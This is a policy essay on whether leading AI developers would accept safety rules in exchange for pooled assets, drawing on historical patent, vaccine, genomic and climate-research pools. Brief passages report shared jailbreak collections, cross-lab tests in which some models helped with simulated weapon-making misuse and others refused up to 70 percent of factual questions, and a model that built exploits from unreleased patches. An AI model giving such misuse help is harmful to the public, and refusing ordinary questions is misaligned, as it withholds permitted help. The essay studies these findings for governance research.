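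The companies got access to data and scientists they couldn't easily find elsewhere. The computing power would have mattered less to them. Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, the largest machine the department had announced by then, was to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, or about a seventh of what OpenAI was using, and it was meant for scientists. The companies also supply much of what is exchanged, including models and cloud services for the laboratories. They may have joined largely to win the government as a customer.

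The president's order attaches conditions that protect the government's data: vetting of users, strict cybersecurity, and compliance with rules on classified information, privacy and exports. Nothing in the order makes access depend on how a company tests or releases its own models, so the agreements don't show what safety rules a leader would accept for the same data. But they do make any other club's offer less attractive. A company that can get federal data from its home state without safety rules has no reason to accept rules from someone else for something similar, unless the home state adds the same rules to its own pool.

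### Records of attacks and incidents

Every leading developer has records of attempts to misuse its models or break into its systems. But it sees only a fraction of what attackers are trying elsewhere, so even the best-informed company can learn from the others.

Suppose a leader spots 60 percent of the jailbreaks in circulation, and three smaller companies each independently spot 30 percent. All four would miss 0.4 × 0.7³ of them, or about 14 percent, so by pooling their data they would know about 86 percent. The leader gains 26 percentage points and each of the others gains 56. The smaller companies still gain more, but the leader's gain is well above zero, unlike its gain from a shared model. The leader's gain would shrink if the companies mostly saw the same attacks.

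The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the best test of this, since four of the five leaders share information under it. The Forum spent a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before that, it had tried a simpler approach by making sure researchers at the other companies heard about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published.

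The Frontier Model Forum reported after the first year that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures. They have also used the arrangement to develop test datasets and guidance for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Forum hasn't published how many attacks the exchange stopped or which company learned the most. Members kept sharing the information, so it was evidently worth something to them, but it could have been anything from useful to indispensable.

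The agreement lets members use the information to improve defences, tests, monitoring or safety research, and for little else. It doesn't oblige them to delay a release or fix a flaw they hear about, and taking part is voluntary. Joining the Frontier Model Forum requires a little more. Under its criteria as of 2024, a company has to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support safety research that includes outside evaluations, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. Meeting these conditions takes money and effort, but not much for a company that spends billions on chips.

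SpaceXAI was still not a member in May 2026. Either it didn't value the information enough to accept even these light conditions, or it wouldn't have met them.

The Forum's own advice suggests it would be risky for a club to ask for more in exchange for the same information. The Forum warns that companies stop sharing if they expect what they share to bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and it recommends against designing exchanges that trigger a duty to report to regulators. Members would soon stop disclosing flaws if the club punished them for it, so the club would have to enforce its rules with evidence from elsewhere, such as inspections.

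Members have also wanted to protect their own businesses. The three companies that exchange information about distillation do so through the Forum. A leading developer has a strong reason to cooperate on this, since it loses customers when others copy its model. But frequent sharing isn't necessarily evidence of greater caution, because a company can readily warn others about copying and still release its next model as fast as before.

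### Testing one another's models

A company's tests can miss the same problems that the people who trained the model missed. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to address this by running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and publishing the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic both learned something from testing each other's models. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons, much more readily than its own models did. Neither company could have bought the other's private tests, so the results added to what each could learn on its own.

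Each company also risked little, because the models tested were already public and the tests were run over the internet, without handing over weights. A test before release would be more useful for safety, because the developer could still change its plans, but it would show a competitor what was coming and when. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot. Neither company had to fix what the other found or hold back a later model that did badly.

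A safety club could add an obligation of that kind. The leader might accept it if the other members' tests were good enough, but its competitors' findings would then influence its release dates. An independent tester would be easier to trust with that influence and would have fewer reasons to copy the model.

### What only governments know

Some knowledge is illegal for companies to have. An AI developer can't assemble the secrets of nuclear weapons design to check whether its model reveals them. The US government already has those secrets, which makes its knowledge perhaps the clearest complementary asset.

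In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, developed a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in early tests. Government specialists supplied warning signs that Anthropic could use to build the filter without learning the underlying secrets. Intelligence about foreign hackers or would-be makers of biological weapons could be useful in the same way.

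A leader reveals little to rivals by accepting such help, though it may reveal a good deal to the government. But the government asked for no new restraint in return, and Anthropic planned to tell the Forum's other members about the approach. Officials want every widely used model to refuse help with a bomb, whoever made it. So whoever holds the knowledge most worth joining a club for also has good reason to give it away.

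### Safety knowledge that also raises capability

Another drawback of the complementary items is that some are dangerous or commercially useful in the wrong hands. Bogaart and colleagues describe an example from ordinary software, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 was given security patches for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. It worked out which flaws the patches repaired and built working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. A shared file of jailbreaks could likewise show anyone who stole it where to attack, and each new member is another place to steal it from.

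What a developer shares can also help its competitors. The Forum's agreement lets members use what they learn to generate artificial training data, to close known gaps in a model's safety, and the same techniques can improve a product. An engineer who has read how a rival stopped its model from inventing facts will still know it when working on the next commercial model, and no auditor could easily tell where an idea came from.

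The Forum deals with this by keeping the exchange narrow, so a leader gives up less by sharing but also receives less. A wider exchange, covering methods that make models more reliable, would work best between companies that expect to learn about as much as they teach, and the leading company may doubt that it would.

### Competition law

Even companies that want to cooperate must consider the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead lists four ways joint safety work might violate it: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive commercial information. US agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors have not represented their position since 2024. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even if their fears are groundless.

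Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another about distillation. They were unsure even though the exchange was narrow, it concerned a shared threat, and the Trump administration had signalled its support.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to pace its development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to do so. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs argue, in effect, that subscribers were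 paying for progress the companies had agreed to withhold.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the idea as an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The suspicion is fair, since a pause that suits five established companies may be disastrous for a sixth that is catching up. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, however, the antitrust lawyer Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

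There may be more agreement about a smaller exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reported that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed one in July 2026 for AI laboratories that share information about threats. It would make the Forum's kind of exchange safer, but it would not cover a rule that members must delay a dangerous model, which is the sort of rule that would bind a leader.

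The law therefore poses the least difficulty for the part of a club that leaders already take part in, and the most for the part they would have to be persuaded to accept. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a standards body that the three companies plan to set up without government oversight. That body would face the same difficulty if its standards delayed products. A club of states would face less, because a company that delays a model to comply with a statute isn't making an agreement with its competitors.

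## Who joined earlier pools of patents, data and samples

American sewing-machine makers pooled their patents in 1856, and companies have since pooled vaccine know-how, genetic data and virus samples. If the argument so far is right, the companies with the most assets of their own should have stayed out of such pools unless the pool held a complementary asset, something they could not make alone. The record mostly fits, but some leaders have stayed out of pools made up entirely of complementary assets, and others have paid for a pool they could have used for free.

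### Patent pools

In a patent pool, companies that own related patents license them as a package. A phone maker that might otherwise need permission from dozens of owners can buy one licence from the pool at one price, and the pool divides the royalties among the owners. Members must offer their patents on those terms, and some pools also require manufacturers that take a licence to offer their own essential patents in return.

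Patents on a technical standard are nearly perfect complements, because a manufacturer that lacks permission for one essential patent risks a lawsuit over the whole product. Lerner and Tirole (2003), in *Efficient Patent Pools*, modelled the range from perfect substitutes, where the last patent adds nothing, to perfect complements, where nothing works without the full set. When complements have separate owners, the total price ends up too high, because each owner ignores the sales that the others lose when it raises its price. A pool can charge less in total than separate owners would and still earn more.

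Suppose manufacturers buy 12 − *P* licences when the full set of patents costs *P*. Two owners who set their prices separately each charge 4, sell 4 licences and earn 16. If they form a pool, they charge 6 for the set, sell 6 and earn 18 each, so neither wants to leave. With six owners, the pool still earns 36, but that is only 6 each. If one leaves and the other five stay together, the outsider and the pool each charge 4 and earn 16, which leaves the five insiders with 3.2 each. *Patent Pool Outsiders* (Mattioli, 2018) describes an economic model with the same result, in which a pool can include all the owners only if there are few of them.

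Patent pools rarely include every company that could join. Layne-Farrar and Lerner (2011), in *To join or not to join*, studied pools built around technical standards. Companies declare which of their patents a standard needs, so the researchers could see which eligible companies hadn't joined. By their estimates, as Mattioli reports them, most pools contained about a third of the eligible companies, and between 10 and 89 percent of the relevant patents. The gap exists partly because companies declare patents essential that an independent expert would reject. But companies were also less likely to join when the pool's rule for dividing royalties would have underpaid them, so some seem to have stayed out deliberately.

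Pools usually divide income by number of patents or members, which underpays the owner of one vital patent. Layne-Farrar and Lerner found that, among companies that did join, those with contributions of similar value were more likely to accept division by number of patents. In Lerner and Tirole's model, a pool whose members may also license separately keeps its members only if each one's share matches the importance of its patent. If the pool charges 10 for the package and the minor patents add 4 to the main patent's value to users, the main patent's owner could license it alone for 6. That owner will therefore want at least 60 percent of the pool's income, but an equal split among five owners would give it 20 percent.

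The sewing-machine pool solved this by paying its strongest member extra. Elias Howe held vital patents and was already collecting a royalty on every machine anyone made. According to Knowledge Ecology International's *Survey of Patent Pools Demonstrates Variety of Purposes and Management Structures*, the pool charged $15 a machine, of which $5 went to Howe and $3 to a legal fund. The four members, including Howe, split the rest equally, so Howe got $6.75 a machine and the others $1.75 each. Howe's extra payment is the negative membership fee from the example of three developers.

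Persuading a reluctant patent owner to join is harder in a pool that pays everyone by the same formula, because the pool can raise that owner's royalties only by raising everybody's, and manufacturers pay the increase. Mattioli argues that manufacturers are sometimes better off with an incomplete pool and a separate licence from the outsider.

Layne-Farrar and Lerner also found that companies that own patents and make products are more likely to join. They need the other owners' patents for their own products. A company that earns its money from royalties doesn't need them, and a legal scholar whom Mattioli cites offered this as a possible reason for Qualcomm's reluctance to join a pool for 3G phone patents. An outsider that makes products has less freedom to demand high royalties. Ruud Peters, a Philips executive, told Mattioli that pool members would respond to an inflated demand by charging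 the outsider the same inflated rate for their own patents. Another interviewee thought an outsider could get 30 or 40 percent more than the pool's rate, but not 300 percent more.

So a pool of complements can attract the leader only if the leader needs them for its own business, and an AI leader needs them much less than a phone maker does. A frontier model runs well without a competitor's model or list of jailbreaks. Patent owners can also sue a manufacturer that goes without a licence, whereas a safety club would have no legal claim on a developer that stayed out of the pool.

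### The COVID-19 Technology Access Pool

The World Health Organization (WHO), Costa Rica and other partners launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool, or C-TAP, in May 2020. Developers of vaccines, tests and treatments were to share their patents, know-how and data with qualified manufacturers worldwide. WHO's *C-TAP* page describes the licences as voluntary, transparent and non-exclusive. Contributors could still collect royalties.

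The strongest companies were Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccines used the new mRNA technology. C-TAP officials met privately with representatives of Moderna and BioNTech, but neither company joined. Nor did Pfizer, whose chief executive had called the idea of the pool "nonsense" and "dangerous". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaccine companies and the U.S. government snubbed WHO initiative to scale up* (2021), the companies were worried about their trade secrets and preferred to license a few factories they chose themselves. Those secrets were valuable, since Moderna expected more than $18 billion in sales that year and the same technology might later yield treatments for malaria, HIV or cancer.

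Unlike a patent, which stays enforceable after it is published, a trade secret is worth little once it gets out. *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* concludes that a voluntary pool is ill suited to manufacturing secrets, because the owner has no good reason to risk disclosure. Leading AI developers are in much the same position, since they protect their weights and training methods mainly by keeping them secret.

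The contributors C-TAP did attract had less to lose. *Make pooling work to end pandemics* (Hochberger, 2022), a study for the Dutch advocacy group Wemos, found that after two and a half years the only contributors were two public research bodies. Spain's national research council had licensed an antibody test, and the US National Institutes of Health had licensed 11 technologies, several of them research tools or early vaccine candidates. Health Policy Watch reported in *WHO Secures First COVID-19 Vaccine Licence from Private Pharmaceutical Company* that the first private vaccine maker, Medigen of Taiwan, joined three years after the launch. WHO (2024) put the final count at six licences covering 15 technologies.

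In Hochberger's study, one vaccine developer showed interest in C-TAP but lost it once regulators had approved its vaccine, which closely fits the prediction. But weaker developers didn't always join either. Talks about CORBEVAX, from Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine, failed while the vaccine still lacked WHO approval.

C-TAP also lacked money, staff and political support, according to everyone Hochberger interviewed. It was running on $300,000 from the health agency Unitaid, €1 million from Spain and €2 million from Belgium. The industry maintained that intellectual property wasn't what kept vaccines from poor countries, and that companies' own arrangements for transferring technology were working. With more money, C-TAP might have signed up more universities and small companies, but it's hard to see what it could have offered Pfizer. The pool held nothing Pfizer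 needed, and Pfizer lost nothing by staying out. C-TAP was closer to an appeal for donations than to a club, so Pfizer's refusal is weak evidence of how a leading company would respond to a real offer.

The Los Angeles Times noted that WHO had little leverage over Moderna but the White House had plenty. American taxpayers had paid for years of mRNA research, and the government held a patent on a technique that both leading vaccines used. By one estimate from New York University, Moderna could owe $1.8 billion for using it in 2021 alone. But the Trump administration backed the companies' refusal to share. Hochberger thinks C-TAP missed its best chance by not pressing governments to make sharing a condition when they were signing contracts to fund and buy vaccines. Once a product has approval, its owner can hold out for better terms. Similarly, a government that wants AI developers to accept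 safety rules would do best to ask before it gives them data, chips or contracts.

C-TAP's successor relies less on leading companies. WHO announced it as the Health Technology Access Pool but now calls it a "Programme". It picks technologies that poorer countries need and helps local manufacturers make them. It has also absorbed a project in which 15 manufacturers are building up their own mRNA production, which could eventually provide vaccines without Moderna's help.

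### The SNP Consortium

A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a place in the genome where one letter of DNA varies from person to person. Researchers can use a dense map of SNPs to find genes that contribute to a disease. In April 1999 ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, agreed to pay about $45 million for a map of 300,000 SNPs. Academic laboratories would do the work and publish it as they went, for anyone to use. Smaglik's *SNPshots* lists Pfizer, Novartis, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Glaxo Wellcome among the ten companies.

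Companies that joined the consortium paid around $3 million each. They didn't have to reveal their own data, and they gave up only the chance to patent the map. The Wellcome Trust contributed $14 million according to Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, or $20 million according to California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME*. The project did much better than planned, making 1.4 million SNPs public by the end of 2001 and eventually 1.8 million, according to *Openness as infrastructure*.

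Rival drug companies had a reason to pay for the SNP map together, because another company might otherwise have owned it. The French company Genset was promising a private map of 60,000 SNPs by the end of 1999, and BioWorld described drug companies as "looking nervously" at Genset's success. Progress Educational Trust's *Consortium to map SNPs for clinical application* reported that free publication was meant to stop smaller companies from patenting the same genes. The drug companies made their money from drugs, which they could still patent, so a free map did not reduce their sales.

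They had already seen the alternative to sharing. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*, a history published in 2025, recounts how SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million in 1993 for exclusive access to one company's collection of gene fragments. The next year Merck put an initial $10 million into producing such fragments for the public, so that nobody could restrict access to them. Merck acted like the richer Bob in the radio example, who wants the station enough to build it alone. Merck wasn't among the ten companies that paid for the SNP map, but it could use the map like everyone else.

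The leaders paid because the sums were small and they didn't want to depend on a private supplier. The threat of exclusion played no part. Leading AI developers might fund shared safety tests or security tools for similar reasons. But a developer that can already use the results for free has no reason to accept rules to get them.

### MELLODDY

Drug companies keep records of the molecules they have tested and what each one did. A competitor could recreate those records only by repeating the experiments, so they would complement even a very large company's own data. They are also among a drug company's most closely guarded assets. From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, used a project called MELLODDY to learn from one another's records without revealing them. The European Union partly funded the project.

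MELLODDY used federated learning, the method suggested earlier for hospital records. Each company trained a model in two parts. One part learned general features of molecules, and the companies combined their updates to it in a way that hid each company's contribution from the others. The other part, which predicted the results of a company's own experiments, stayed private. Together, the ten companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements covering over 21 million molecules.

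All ten partners ended up with modestly better models than they could have trained alone. They reported that the models were about 4 percent better at sorting molecules into active and inactive ones and about 2 percent better at estimating how active they were. The range of molecules for which a model could make confident predictions grew by about 10 percent. The models improved most at predicting a drug's safety and what the body does with it. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

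A gain of a few percent was worthwhile because the companies gave up so little for it. They supplied staff and computing power but kept their data, and MELLODDY had no rules about how they developed or sold drugs. In the earlier sum, the project brought L, the loss from letting rivals use a member's assets, close to zero, so A, the gain from complementary assets, didn't need to be large. A safety club could copy the technique, but a gain of that size would offset very little C, the burden of its rules. A developer is unlikely to delay a major release for a model that is 4 percent better at one kind of task. Even with so little to give up, some leading drug companies may not have thought joining worthwhile, since Pfizer, Roche and the American company Merck weren't among the ten members.

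### Influenza viruses and the pandemic agreement

The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework comes closest to a safety club, because companies must accept duties to get something they need. It grew out of a dispute in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories, complaining that foreign companies turned them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's member states agreed on the framework in 2011.

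Laboratories around the world send influenza viruses with pandemic potential to a network that WHO coordinates. A manufacturer that wants these viruses must sign a contract, in which a vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list. These include donating at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a combined total of about $28 million a year, roughly half of what the network cost to run when this arrangement began.

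GSK, Sanofi and Seqirus, which are among the largest makers of influenza vaccine, all signed. Even a vaccine maker with excellent factories can't invent the strain that will cause the next pandemic, so it needs a sample quickly from whichever country the strain appears in. Signing also does little to strengthen its rivals, since they can get the same viruses on the same terms.

The main duty also takes effect only in an influenza pandemic, and there hasn't been one since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver the doses or whether their home states would let them. In the spring of 2021, during its own COVID-19 disaster, India stopped almost all vaccine exports, although dozens of poorer countries were relying on them. A safety rule that delayed releases would cost an AI developer money from the first year, so the signed influenza contracts are weak evidence that a leading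 developer would accept it.

The framework's contracts cover physical samples but not genetic sequences, a gap that matters for any club built on data. A laboratory can now rebuild a virus from its sequence, and researchers post many sequences online. A company that can work from the sequence needs the sample less and so has less reason to sign.

The pandemic agreement that WHO's member states adopted in May 2025 would close the gap and extend the bargain beyond influenza. It ties both samples and sequence data to a system of benefits. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. The agreement left the details of the system to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which countries aimed to bring before WHO's assembly in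 May 2026. States can't sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex.

Access to sequence data became one of the main disputes in the negotiations. Many developing countries wanted users to identify themselves and accept a contract before they could see a sequence, while richer countries and many scientists worried that this would slow research. A safety club would also have to decide whether to set such conditions on access to its test results and records of attacks.

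The United States has stayed out of the agreement and left WHO in January 2026. An American manufacturer could still sign a contract with WHO, but the US government wouldn't be pressing it to.

### How much the cases can prove

| Pool | What members shared | What they owed | Did the strongest join? | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing-machine pool, 1856 | Patents | Licensing at the pool's rate | Yes, Howe | Extra royalties |
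| Pools for modern standards | Essential patents | Licensing at the pool's rate, for a share set by formula | Often not; Qualcomm was reluctant over 3G | More to earn alone |
| C-TAP | Know-how for vaccines, tests and treatments | Open licences to qualified manufacturers | No | Risk to trade secrets, with nothing in return |
| SNP Consortium | A genetic map, free to all | About $3 million each | Mostly; Merck did not | Keeping the map out of private hands |
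| MELLODDY | Model updates from private data | Staff and computing power | Some; Pfizer and Roche did not | Better predictions without revealing data |
| Influenza framework | Virus samples | Yearly payments, and vaccine or licences in a pandemic | Yes | No other quick source of new strains |

Leaders joined when the pool held something they lacked, when it paid them extra, or when it kept an important input out of private hands. In the last three cases, they also kept their most valuable secrets. The table shows a good deal about what leaders want from a pool and what they fear losing. It shows almost nothing about how much restraint they would accept, because none of the pools required a leader to hold back its main product.

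These six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't a fair sample, because pools that never started leave little trace. Mattioli could study closely only the patent pools that had formed, and one patent owner told him that a critical mass has to join before there is any cooperation. If leaders' refusals often stop a pool at the planning stage, the pools that did form make leaders look more willing to join than they are. The drug companies also helped to design the SNP Consortium and MELLODDY, which helps explain why the terms suited them. A government that wrote a club's terms without the leading AI developers could expect them to be less willing to join than the drug companies were.

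Layne-Farrar and Lerner's data are better in this respect because they cover the companies that stayed out as well as those that joined, but they still leave out standards for which nobody formed a pool. Four of the other five cases come from medicine and involve many of the same companies, so they aren't really independent. The overlap does allow one comparison, because Pfizer helped pay for the SNP map in 1999 and turned down C-TAP two decades later. Much had changed in between, but the first pool had asked Pfizer for a few million dollars, while the second asked for the know-how behind its most valuable new product.

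## Whether members would really shut a leader out

C-TAP held nothing that Pfizer wanted. A safety club might assemble a pool that a leading developer did want, but the developer could still refuse the rules and wait for the members to share with it anyway. They may do so if they want its models or its records of attacks badly enough. In the three-developer example, the leader's stock of models and data was worth 60 to the other two, and they would lose all of it by shutting the leader out.

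The club's offer is an example of issue linkage, which means making cooperation a party wants conditional on cooperation it would rather avoid. Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan explain the principle in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions* (2000). If A wants B's help on one issue and B wants A's help on another, they can make a deal that covers both. Economists have proposed this as a remedy for free-riding on climate policy. Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, but a group of countries can keep at least some results of joint research to itself. If access to those results depends on cutting emissions, a country that wants them has a reason to cut.

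One alternative is to pay reluctant countries. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues point out in *Back to Kyoto?* (2002) that governments hardly ever do this in climate negotiations. The payments have to come in advance, so payers have a reason to understate their expected gains and recipients have a reason to exaggerate their expected losses. AI developers could similarly misstate their gains and losses if a club offered to pay them.

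### Bringing the United States back to Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. In March 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States, which had produced about a third of those countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Buchner and colleagues asked whether the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union could bring the United States back by offering joint research only if it accepted its Kyoto limit. The case resembles a safety club's problem with a leading developer, because the United States was a very large source of the harm and a heavy spender on research.

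They modelled the decision as a two-stage game. Each country first decides whether to join. Then all of them choose how much to invest, how much to spend on research and, unless Kyoto has already fixed it, how far to cut emissions. Members choose together to maximise their combined welfare, while each outsider maximises its own. The EU, Japan and the former Soviet Union keep to their Kyoto limits throughout, so they can withhold only research.

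The numbers come from ETC-RICE, a version of a climate and economic model that Nordhaus and a colleague built. It divides the world into six regions. Research spending adds to a region's stock of knowledge, which raises output and lowers emissions per unit of output. Some of this knowledge reaches every region. A parameter called beta (β) sets how much extra knowledge flows only among members of the research club. Buchner and colleagues tried six values of β, from 0.10 to 1.50, rather than estimating it. They also ruled out international trading of emission permits, which gave issue linkage its best chance of working, because trading would have made the limits cheaper to meet and the research less necessary.

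The offer would be pointless if the United States wanted to limit its emissions anyway, but at every β in the model, it would rather share in the research without a limit than with one. The table shows the other results, with each country's welfare measured by its total consumption and later years given less weight.

| β | Does joining pay for the US? | Once in, does the US lose by leaving? | Is the EU better off shutting the US out, to 2010? | And to 2050? |
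|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.20 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.33 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 0.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.00 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1.50 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The United States gains from joining only if β is at least 0.66, and even then it gains less than a tenth of one percent of its consumption up to 2050. The EU and Japan each gain about half a percent. They already bear the cost of their Kyoto limits, whereas the United States would take on a new cost, and its research would benefit its partners a good deal. A leading AI developer would likewise take on a new cost and gain less from joining than its partners would.

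Once all four are in, the United States loses by leaving at any β from 0.20 upwards. This threshold is lower because a country that leaves misses out on research the other three continue to share, whereas before the deal nobody is sharing any. None of those three gains by dropping out of the research at any β.

So far the plan works, provided that β is high enough. But it relies on the other three carrying out their threat to shut the United States out if it refuses, and by then they can no longer influence its decision. Their alternative is to share research with it while it emits as much as it likes, so the threat is credible only if they would be better off shutting it out. Over the period to 2050, the EU would never be better off doing so. Buchner and colleagues conclude that the United States could refuse and expect not to be shut out.

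They give two reasons. In their model, joint research is worth more to the three than American emission cuts are, so the three would rather give up the cuts. They also argue that the three benefit more from the research than the United States does and therefore lose more if it is excluded. Their figures don't support the second reason. From a β of 0.66 upwards, the United States loses just over 1 percent of its consumption to 2050 when the others shut it out, and none of the others loses as much. The EU loses between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. But a threat can fail even if it hurts its target more than the people making it, because once the target has refused, any loss to those people is a reason for them to back down.

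### How far to trust the numbers

In the results to 2010, the EU, Japan and the former Soviet Union would all carry out the threat at a β of 0.20, back down at 0.33, carry it out again at 0.66 and back down at 1.00. There is no obvious economic reason for this. A higher β should make a research club of three more valuable to its members, yet Japan's consumption in such a club falls by 4 percent between 0.20 and 0.33 and then recovers almost completely at 0.66. The gain that makes the threat credible for Japan at 0.66 is only 0.4 percent. Jumps ten times as large as that gain suggest that the computer's solutions are imprecise.

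The results to 2050 have similar problems. Buchner and colleagues give different figures for two of the payoffs in different tables, and in each case using the other figure would reverse that country's preference. The best evidence for the conclusion comes from the EU, whose figures agree wherever they appear and which prefers to keep sharing at all six values of β, though by only 0.02 percent when β is 0.20. The threshold for leaving is doubtful too, because the payoff to the United States outside the club also jumps up and down as β rises.

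The threshold for joining is more reliable. The American payoff inside the club rises smoothly with β and overtakes the payoff from staying out at roughly β = 0.58, based on linear interpolation between the tested values. The most useful finding for a safety club is therefore that a country that does a lot of its own research needs a large members-only benefit before it gains from joining. The finding about the threat is plausible but needs support from other evidence.

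### Research without emission limits

If members would rather back down, they could drop the limits and cooperate only on research. The economist Scott Barrett had suggested a similar approach, combining joint research with shared technical standards. Buchner and colleagues tested joint research without the standards. Cooperation among the four industrialised regions was profitable and stable at a β of 0.20 or higher, but it raised world emissions by about 13 percent in 2010 and by 48 or 49 percent in 2050. If every region took part, emissions still rose by about 2 percent in 2010 and 10 percent in 2050.

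Much of the increase comes from the baseline, in which the EU, Japan and the former Soviet Union kept their Kyoto limits permanently. But emissions per unit of output also rose. The new knowledge raised emissions by making economies grow more than it lowered them by making production cleaner. When the four regions combined joint research with limits, emissions were lower than under research alone.

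A safety club that backed down could make the same mistake. If the members let a leader use the pool without accepting the rules, they might speed up the development of more capable models while giving up the means of making those models safer. The risk would be greatest if they shared training methods and computing power. It would be small if they shared a filter for questions about nuclear weapons, which does little to make a model more capable.

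### What members would rather give away

Tol and colleagues had earlier studied a narrower pool of only technology for cutting emissions. In their model, a coalition of countries threatens to withhold this technology from a country that leaves. In their main case, the country's loss from being cut off is a thousandth of what it gains by free-riding, and in the most favourable version without side benefits it is about a thirtieth. The loss is small because a country that cares little about the climate has little use for cheaper ways to protect it. It becomes substantial only when emission cuts also bring the country private benefits such as cleaner air, and even with unrealistically large benefits it is 57 percent of the gain from free-riding.

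A developer that cares little about safety would hardly miss a tool that only improves safety, but it would miss warnings about attempts to steal its models, because those protect its business.

Tol and colleagues also concluded that withholding technology is never a credible threat, since the country outside can withhold its own in return, leaving both sides worse off. A tariff is different because it can benefit the countries that impose it. The threat becomes more believable as the coalition grows relative to the country it threatens. A club could therefore exclude a small laboratory much more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models and expertise the other members would miss.

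In the model in *Research cooperation and international standards in a model of coalition stability* (Lessmann and Edenhofer, 2011), members can credibly keep research to themselves if it raises productivity, but not if it makes emission cuts cheaper. Everyone benefits when emissions fall, so members have a reason to want outsiders to have the cheaper methods. The finding on productivity seems to contradict that of Buchner and colleagues, where members wanted to keep sharing research that raised output. But when Lessmann and Edenhofer presented an earlier version of the model in 2008, they listed differences between regions as an extension still to be made. If all the countries are alike, none is a research leader whose exclusion would especially hurt the others.

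This suggests that members of a safety club would often give outsiders their pure safety research, as the Frontier Model Forum already does with some of its findings. They would be more willing to withhold whatever helps a company compete, but a leader usually has better versions already.

### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

The European Union has shut out two strong research nations. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of about €95.5 billion. Countries outside the EU can pay to become associated members, which lets their researchers win grants and lead projects on much the same terms as EU researchers.

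The EU had already excluded Switzerland from the previous programme once. As Dixon recounts in *Is the European horizon now clear for Swiss researchers?* (2025), Swiss voters backed limits on immigration from the EU in 2014, and their government then declined to extend free movement to Croatians. Switzerland got partial membership that September and full membership in 2017. In May 2021 it broke off seven years of talks on a broader agreement with the EU, and in June the EU told it that it would be an outsider in Horizon Europe too. The Swiss president said the government had known about this risk when it ended the talks, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss president*. The threat of exclusion was credible enough, but it didn't keep Switzerland in the talks.

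The United Kingdom agreed terms for joining Horizon Europe in its December 2020 trade deal with the EU. The EU then refused to complete the arrangement while the two sides disputed trade rules for Northern Ireland. A British minister called the dispute an "unrelated issue" in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Horizon Europe* (2023). According to AFP's *UK rejoins key European science program after post-Brexit row* (2023), the EU held that Britain first had to honour its commitments in full.

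Both countries could afford to replace the EU funding. Switzerland set aside 6.15 billion francs for its researchers, according to Le News' *Switzerland locked out of EU research project* (2021), and Britain paid for grants its researchers won. Exclusion reduced Swiss spending at first. Swissinfo reported that federal research funding was 413 million francs lower in 2021 than in 2019, mainly because Switzerland had stopped paying into the EU programme.

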